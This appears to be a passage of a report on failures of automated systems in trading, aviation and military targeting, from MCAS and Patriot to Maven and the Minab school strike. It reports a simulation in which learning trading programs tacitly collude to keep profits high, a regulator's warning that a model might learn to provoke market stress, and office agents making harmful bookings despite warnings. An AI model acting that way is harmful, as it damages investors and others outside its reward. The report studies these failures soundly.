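The fund's program and Knight's router were both fixed code. Svetlova reported in 2022 that about 80% of trading was automated but that advanced AI accounted for only a small part of it. AI's share has probably grown since, but firms keep their methods secret, and most public evidence about trading systems that use machine learning comes from theory and simulation.

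She describes several ways they could make markets less stable. Firms that buy models and data from the same few suppliers may all sell at once. People who no longer understand what their programs are doing may switch them off at the same moment, which removes buyers when they are needed. Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology blamed synchronised losses among AI models for the market fall of 16 March 2020, when major share indices dropped by 12–13%. That case is hard to judge because the coronavirus also gave people good reasons to sell.

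Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied a different danger in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. The programs learned to hold back and kept profits above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Competing programs should trade more heavily, which moves the price towards the true value and leaves little profit.

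This happened in two ways:

- When there was little random trading to obscure what the others were doing, the programs learned to watch the price. If it suggested that one of them had traded too aggressively, the others traded aggressively as well and wiped out its gains, so restraint paid better.
- When there was a lot of random trading, an aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck. The programs marked it as a poor choice and stopped trying it, so they never found out that it usually paid. Since they all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

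The researchers call the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both can make prices less informative and the market less liquid, which harms investors whose losses don't count in the programs' reward. The second requires no foresight, though an outsider might suspect a deliberate scheme from the profits in either case. The study used simple learning programs in an artificial market, so its results show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

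The European Central Bank wrote in 2024 that the risk AI poses to the financial system would depend on how widely firms adopt it and how few suppliers they rely on. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then act alike under stress. It also said that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. The committee did not report that any model had done so. Such a model would have to predict the effects of its trades far better than the program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010, which caused trouble because it couldn't detect how its selling was affecting the market.

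## Investigations of aviation failures

Like the fund's selling program in the Flash Crash, the Boeing 737 MAX software MCAS lacked information about the harm it was doing, including how close the aircraft was to the ground. It activated by mistake on two flights within five months, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up at a steep angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for MCAS in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). MCAS helped the MAX meet a rule that the controls must not become lighter as an aircraft nears a stall, and it made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator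 training.

A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them, depending on which flight control computer was in charge of that flight. When the reading was too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so also reset MCAS, so it acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

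Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that more movement was needed at low speeds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two full activations without correction could move it to the end of its travel.

KNKT lists the inputs to the MCAS rule: whether the aircraft was on the ground, the flap position, the angle of attack, how fast the nose was rising or falling, and two measures of airspeed. The list does not include altitude, so MCAS followed its rule correctly throughout the descent but could not detect that the aircraft was approaching the ground.

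A pilot who is stalling near the ground also has to lower the nose, so altitude alone would not have solved the problem. The other vane, which was giving a normal reading, would have been more useful. The pilots' actions were also evidence. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cut off any electric command to lower the nose, but Boeing designed MCAS to override this cutoff. Each time the crew trimmed the nose up, the correction reset MCAS.

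### Three crews with the same problem

On 28 October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Two crews flew the aircraft with this vane, and an Ethiopian Airlines crew encountered a similar fault the following March.

| Flight | Difference between the vanes | What the crew did | Outcome |
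|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | about 21° | Switched off electric trim after 12 activations | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | about 21° | Countered more than 20 activations, but not the last few in full | All 189 aboard died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | about 59° | Switched off electric trim, then apparently switched it back on | All 157 aboard died |

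The first crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution. The captain knew that mechanics had just replaced the vane, and he asked an off-duty pilot on board to help. But he did not record in the aircraft's log that the stall warning had shaken his control column throughout the flight, or that he had switched off the trim, so the next crew took off without that information.

The captain of Lion Air 610 kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose back up after each MCAS activation. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming this took. In one activation, MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, where zero is fully nose-down, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. At that rate, two more activations would have moved the trim to fully nose-down. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force,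 above the 75 pounds that regulations allow, and the aircraft was still descending.

The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but the NTSB reports that they had not first returned the aircraft to balance, so they still had to pull hard to hold the nose up. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had switched the trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

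Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the Ethiopian crew bears. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, gives repeated MCAS activations as the only probable cause. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months earlier, and that a bird had most likely knocked the vane off. Both sides can be right about the facts. Recovery was possible, but only one of the three crews managed it, so Boeing was wrong to count on crews recovering.

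### The assumption about pilots

Boeing had assumed, following federal guidance, that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The captain of Lion Air 610 reacted within that time, but not in the way Boeing had assumed. He pulled back on the column less than two seconds after the first MCAS activation began, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been lowering the nose for ten seconds. At the second activation, he took eight seconds to use them.

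The fault also looked different from the one that pilots had learned to recognise. In a typical "runaway stabiliser", the stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved it, stopped, and moved it again after the pilots had corrected it. Meanwhile, the crew had to deal with the other warnings that Boeing's simulator tests had left out. The NTSB compares this with the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked their airspeed probes.

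The assumption that pilots would cope affected the design as well as the training. It led Boeing to rate an unwanted activation as "major" rather than "hazardous", the next category up. The lower rating let Boeing rely on one vane and skip a detailed analysis of how the system might fail. Boeing's pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would fully undo each before the next. The simulator tests used only the original limit of 0.6 degrees.

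KNKT argues that the higher rating, hazardous, would have ruled out relying on a single vane. A hazardous failure may happen at most once in 10 million flight hours, and KNKT estimated that vanes on the MAX had failed about once per million, though that estimate rests on one failure in a young fleet. Across all 737s, Boeing counted 25 stall warnings during or soon after takeoff in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million. Faulty vanes caused most of these warnings, which puts the vane's failure rate close to the limit. The vane was quite reliable, but Boeing had let it control a system that could bring down the aircraft.

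A warning that the two vanes disagreed would have helped both the pilots and the mechanics. Boeing intended every MAX to have one, but a software error made it work only with an optional display that about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

### What the redesign supplied

After the first crash, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The procedure again relied on the crew, and the second crash happened four months later. The regulator grounded the MAX and approved its return only after a much broader redesign, which FAA (2020) describes.

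| Change | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both vanes and stays off if they differ by 5.5° or more | A check on the input |
| MCAS activates once, and not again until the reading has returned to normal | An end to the repeated activations |
| MCAS stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the nose with the column | A limit on the harm from a mistake |
| A monitor shuts off erroneous trim commands from the flight computers | Protection that does not depend on the pilots' reaction time |
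| The warning that the vanes disagree works on every aircraft | Notice of the fault for pilots and mechanics |
| Eight new or revised procedures, and further training | Knowledge of what the system does |

The first change alone would have kept MCAS off on all three flights. When the two vanes disagree, the software cannot identify which is wrong, so it leaves MCAS off. This is acceptable because the aircraft needs MCAS only in unusual manoeuvres. An automatic system that has to act all the time would need a way to identify the faulty sensor.

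Even with these changes, MCAS has no information about the ground. The redesigned system is safer because it stops when its data is doubtful and because it can do less. Engineers assessed the consequences of its actions in advance, through more than 60,000 hours of work by the FAA and over 4,000 hours of flight and simulator testing by Boeing.

Boeing first concentrated on when MCAS should activate and reset. A wider review then found an extremely unlikely computer failure, different from the fault that had caused the crashes, that would also have required the pilots to respond quickly. The new monitor removes that danger. Knight Capital, by contrast, had repaired one trading desk without asking which of its other systems could send mistaken orders. The regulator has reversed Boeing's original assumption by requiring that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, a safe flight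 must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

### Qantas Flight 72

A second or third sensor helps only if the software uses it well. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, for everything it measured. Two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the nose down. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured.

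The other two units were working correctly throughout, and the computers had a filter for false readings. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that the filter was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart from one unit. A filter that ignores a sudden jump for a fixed time will reject a single spike, but another spike can get through if it arrives just as that time runs out.

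An aircraft cruising steadily does not meet the air at a steep angle for an instant and then at a normal one. A person who saw the readings from all three units side by side would probably have suspected the odd one. But that would have taken more than a moment, and the computers act continuously, so even a correct suspicion would probably have come too late to prevent the first dive.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The ATSB found two other occasions when a data unit had behaved similarly without upsetting the aircraft. The flaw had stayed hidden through years of flying because it took effect only when a rare fault coincided with unlucky timing. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

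### The JetBlue flight of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather. Twenty-two of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's text in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

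JetBlue traced the fault to one of the elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The autopilot stayed on, according to the airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. France's investigators, the BEA, estimate in their preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The autopilot thus limited the harm done by another automatic system, in about the time that federal guidance gives a pilot to begin responding.

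Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data these computers use. In November, Europe's aviation regulator ordered airlines to fit A319s, A320s and A321s with computers that did not have the problem. It warned that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose, without any command (*U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, Flying). Airlines around the world grounded aircraft while they upgraded them. This time the correction reached the whole fleet after one incident, in which nobody died.

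The correction came quickly, but the cause is still uncertain. The French notice says that the dive probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another, and it does not mention radiation. Injured passengers emphasize the switch in a lawsuit alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring glitch during such switches (AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*). Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data might cause one computer to hand over to the other, but the notice does not establish this. The NTSB has published a factual report but has not yet ruled on a cause.

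### Überlingen

In the opposite kind of accident, people overrule a machine's correct advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision warning system that exchanges signals with other aircraft so that it can advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

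At about the same time, a controller at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), an early account of the voice recordings, reports that the crew did not respond at first and that the controller repeated the instruction 14 seconds later. The crew then acknowledged it and descended. The aircraft collided 31 seconds after that, killing all 71 people aboard both planes, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety library.

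Germany's accident investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The Boeing's crew obeyed but died because the other crew did not. TCAS coordinates its advice between two aircraft, so the advice is safe only if both crews follow it. The system had correctly predicted what its advice would achieve if both crews complied.

The Tupolev crew had conflicting guidance, so it would be unfair to put their actions down to distrust of machines. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, one part of their manual forbade manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, but other guidance favoured the controller, and the pilot's guide to TCAS called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. The investigators recommended that crews always follow TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they also criticised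 unclear international rules and, most of all, Skyguide's training and safety management.

A pilot who learned from Überlingen to obey an automated system, and from the 737 MAX to switch one off, would have to work out which lesson applied in an emergency, and neither crew had long to do that. Regulators can decide in advance for each system, based on its record and the information it uses. TCAS gets its information from the other aircraft and has a long record of working well, whereas MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack vane.

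### Trusting one source

In three of these accidents, a crew or a computer acted on one bad source while a better one was available. MCAS had a second vane on the other side of the nose, the Qantas computers had two working data units, and the Tupolev's crew had TCAS. The JetBlue case may belong with them if corrupted data turns out to be the cause, but not if the switch between computers was at fault.

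Comparing two sensor readings would have kept MCAS off, and a better filter would have ignored the spikes in the Qantas data. Neither of these simple checks would have required software that understands what a crash is. This suggests that fast systems can be safe without a detailed model of consequences, at least when their task is narrow and engineers know which inputs can fail.

None of these cases can show how a learned model would behave, because MCAS, the Airbus flight computers and TCAS all ran on fixed code. Investigators could trace each movement to the rule that produced it.

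### Which lessons apply to learned systems

A crew facing several alarms may take even longer to understand a neural network's mistake than a fixed rule's, because nobody can give them a short description of what the network does. The limit on MCAS's authority also suits neural networks, because engineers can set a fixed cap on how far any program may move a control surface without knowing how the program reaches its decisions.

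Comparing two sources is only partly applicable to AI systems. Two angle-of-attack vanes usually fail separately, but two copies of the same trained model will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. An independent check would need different sensors, a differently trained model or a simple fixed rule. Doing nothing when sources disagree is also harder for a system that has to keep steering.

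A learned model might handle a faulty vane better than MCAS did if its training included broken sensors, because it could learn that a 21-degree gap between the vanes means a fault and not a stall. A model trained only with working sensors would have no reason to learn this, and it might come to rely on whichever reading had been most useful. Its makers would then have repeated Boeing's mistake of relying on a single sensor, without having decided to do so.

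More information may help AI agents less than it helped MCAS. MCAS went wrong because it lacked a fact, and supplying that fact fixed the problem. The office agents that made harmful bookings already had the relevant facts. Investigators of such an agent would have to find out whether it received the warning, whether it recognised the danger, and whether either affected its choice. A flight recorder that stores just inputs and commands would answer only the first question.

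Readable code and learned models differ most in how they can be tested. If a fault appears once in 28 million flight hours, 4,000 hours of ordinary flying have about one chance in 7,000 of revealing it. Engineers who can read a filter's code can work out which pattern of spikes will defeat it and test that pattern. With a learned model, they have to search for such patterns by trial and error and can't be sure they have found them all.

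*Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that Democrats on the House transportation committee asked in October 2026 for a review of how the FAA had assessed the tool's risks. The FAA could require that MCAS never activate twice in response to one high reading, and engineers could check that the code followed this rule. With a learned controller, the surest way to get the same guarantee is to put the rule in separate fixed code that can block the model's commands.

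## Investigations of military failures

The redesigned MCAS stays off when its two sensors disagree, and the aircraft flies on safely. A missile crew has no equally safe choice, because holding fire can also kill people. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that a timing error had made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to leave the computer running for so long.

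In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot failed in the opposite way and shot down two friendly aircraft.

### How Patriot chose its targets

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them by characteristics such as their flight path and whether they answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. This signal is a coded radio message that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer automatically.

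*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how operators control the firing of Patriot missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight in both modes.

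Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and an object's identity is often unclear. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds left too little time for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army ended the war with great confidence in the mode. Hawley warned in an unpublished paper the next year that this would lead to problems.

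Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths, and the board called the defence a substantial success.

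### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

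- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could match them.
- The Tornado did not answer the IFF signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.
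- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The planners who set the aircraft's route home had not taken the position of the Patriot batteries into account.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

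If the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. Waiting seems the obvious choice only in hindsight, now that we know the object was an aircraft. The military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules. The British board agreed that they had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

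### The US Navy F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

By then commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again, so they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

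The officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a new type that uses its own seeker to search for its target as it gets close. It found no ballistic missile and instead hit a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The officer either had not known or had not remembered what his order would do, so in this report's terms, his consequence model of the machine was wrong. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

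The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but left the batteries of little use against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before crews can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

### Few missiles among many aircraft

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the system recognises every real missile but also mistakes a small share of friendly flights for missiles.

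| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

The two shootdowns correspond to an error rate of 1 in 20,500 friendly flights. A system can therefore judge 99.995% of friendly flights correctly and still be wrong nearly one time in five when it fires. The calculation is rough because many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several.

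If there had been 900 incoming missiles and the system had made the same two errors, only 0.2% of its alarms would have been false. Training crews to trust the system makes sense for that kind of war, and the Defense Science Board said the largely automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks. Nobody had adapted the procedure to a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly.

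The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley also wanted crews to question the machine, but he doubted that they could do it reliably. He recalls a general describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control. He accepts that some attacks require automation, because many missiles arriving together would overwhelm people. The Army has since taught crews to check the computer's classifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still happen when a test departs from its script.

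Ding argues that the most important mistakes came much earlier. Tests had already shown that Patriot could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this or taught operators about it. The Defense Science Board was likewise "puzzled" that nobody had fixed identification friend or foe (IFF) problems seen in many exercises. Ding blames a procurement process in which soldiers first try software when it is nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. By contrast, the programmers of the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul had worked with its users from the start. When the number of flights overwhelmed it, they made several repairs within 12 hours. This example is limited evidence, though, because it covers only one operation and a scheduling failure is less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch.

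### The USS Vincennes

Unlike the people in the Patriot cases, who accepted a machine's error, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct data from their machine. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

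The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares recordings from the USS Vincennes's Aegis combat system with the crew's testimony. The system recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them.

The first error was misidentifying the airliner. An operator picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced an F-14, but the airliner was not sending that code. His equipment did not follow a moving aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand, so it was probably still receiving signals from the airport, where the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

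The second error came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, when a crew member reported that the aircraft was losing altitude. The display at his own station would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. A medical team suggested the explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack disregard evidence that doesn't fit. Intelligence reports had given the crew good reason to expect an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July.

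Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The aircraft was heading for the ship and not answering warnings, and a hostile aircraft could have attacked from its true altitude of over 13,000 feet. If Crowe was right, reading the altitude correctly would probably not have saved the airliner. The crew needed evidence of who was aboard, and Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Rogers had learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and Crist estimated that he had less than a minute to decide.

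Aegis's data was accurate but hard to use. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for displaying the rate of climb. The large screens in front of the captain could not show current altitude. Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number automatically and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the Navy aircraft descending. Crowe recommended looking into a display that showed whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

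By Ding's count, the investigators mention Rogers more than 70 times and never mention RCA. Blaming the crew is partly fair, since a glance at one readout would have exposed the altitude error. But correct data is of limited use to people under such pressure if they have to do arithmetic to understand it.

### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

In 1983, the Soviet officer Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be false. He had evidence that the warning system could not use. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstruct what probably happened. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a satellite was monitoring the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The sun, the missile fields and the satellite were aligned so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it resembled the hot exhaust of a missile. The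 system reported one launch, then four more.

Petrov decided that five missiles were too few for a real attack, which he expected to be massive because the United States would need to cripple the Soviet Union before it could respond. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellite system, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

Someone could have programmed the computer to ignore fewer than, say, 50 launches, but only after thinking of Petrov's argument. The system represented heat and position, but not what an American president would hope to achieve by firing five missiles, so more computing power or more readings from the same satellite would not have helped. Petrov's argument could also have been wrong, because an enemy might open with a small strike or launch a few missiles by accident.

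Petrov could doubt the alarm more easily than Rogers or the Patriot crew could doubt theirs, because no missile was about to hit him within a minute and radar could confirm or contradict the satellites before warheads arrived. It is also uncertain what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and Forden and colleagues say that the Soviet arrangements for authorising a launch are unclear.

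Petrov believed that the investigators tried to blame him to avoid admitting that the system had gone into service too soon. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the missile fields from a different angle. As with the second vane on the 737 MAX, an independent view could expose this error without anyone having to guess the enemy's intentions.

### What Maven does

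The newest military systems mostly help people choose targets. The US military's best-known one is Maven, which *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes as having two main parts. One is a set of computer-vision models, trained on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery, that pick out objects such as vehicles. The other is software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which shows information from drones, radar, satellites and text on a single display.

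Maven supplied targeting information for US air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials as saying that Maven identified top-priority targets in the 2026 war and helped choose the weapons for them.

People approve the strikes. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude during the Iran war. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision.

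During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, the AI system Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

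The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is accurate, the mistake was about who was in it and what they intended, which the commander had to judge. Better detection gave the commander another decision to make during a raid without the information needed to make it well.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

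Sources differ on how many people died in the strike on the Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. It appeared in a partisan newsletter and relays a Bloomberg investigation. The news site GZERO Media gives at least 168 dead, Klare over 170, and Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* between 175 and 180. Some of the lower figures count only children.

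An outdated record is the most consistent detail in accounts of the strike. Briefly reports that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classified the building as a military facility because nobody had updated the entry after the building became a school. GZERO Media reports that the US military thought it was hitting a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Someone may have had information that could have prevented the strike. *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a news report in which people familiar with the investigation said that others had missed an analyst's remarks and that US intelligence systems were not connected to one another. O'Connor's account of the war also mentions ignored warnings.

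People have drawn different conclusions from these reports:

- **Human error.** People failed to update the database and to pass on what they knew. GZERO Media argues that AI attracts blame even when there is no evidence that anyone used it, and that outdated intelligence was the likely cause.
- **Over-reliance on AI.** Bloomberg's sources, as Erfan relays them, said that an internal Pentagon review had found too much reliance on AI, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. By this account, the military used software for checks that had once taken analysts hours. Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.
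- **Bad data that moved too fast.** The record was wrong before any software used it, but the pace of the strikes left people less chance to notice.

The third explanation can include the other two and fits the reports best. It is unproven because a slow process would also have failed if its operators had consulted only the same database. Speed mattered if more time would have led someone to look at a recent image or ask the analyst, but only a detailed record of who checked what, and when, could establish that.

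The Pentagon has not published such a record. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). O'Connor wrote in late November that the Pentagon had still not released them. That month, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum had to rely on the available evidence to examine whether the strike broke the laws of war (2026, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*).

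### Does AI make targeting more precise?

Supporters of Maven say that it makes strikes more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. This is plausible, because software that combines many sources can reveal things that an analyst with one video feed would miss, possibly including civilians. It can also save time. Crowe made this argument for Aegis even after the Vincennes disaster, noting that its long-range radar gave operators more time to gather data and make considered judgments. At Minab, a system that compared the database entry with recent images might have flagged the school. If investigators are right that the intelligence systems weren't connected, the remedy may include more of the data-sharing that Maven is supposed to provide.

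Shabibi looked for evidence of this benefit in Somalia by comparing civilian harm before and after Maven arrived at a base used by US special forces there in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026, and The Intercept titled it *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

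The comparison counts against confident claims that AI protects civilians, but it cannot isolate Maven's effect. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The official who led Maven's introduction described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

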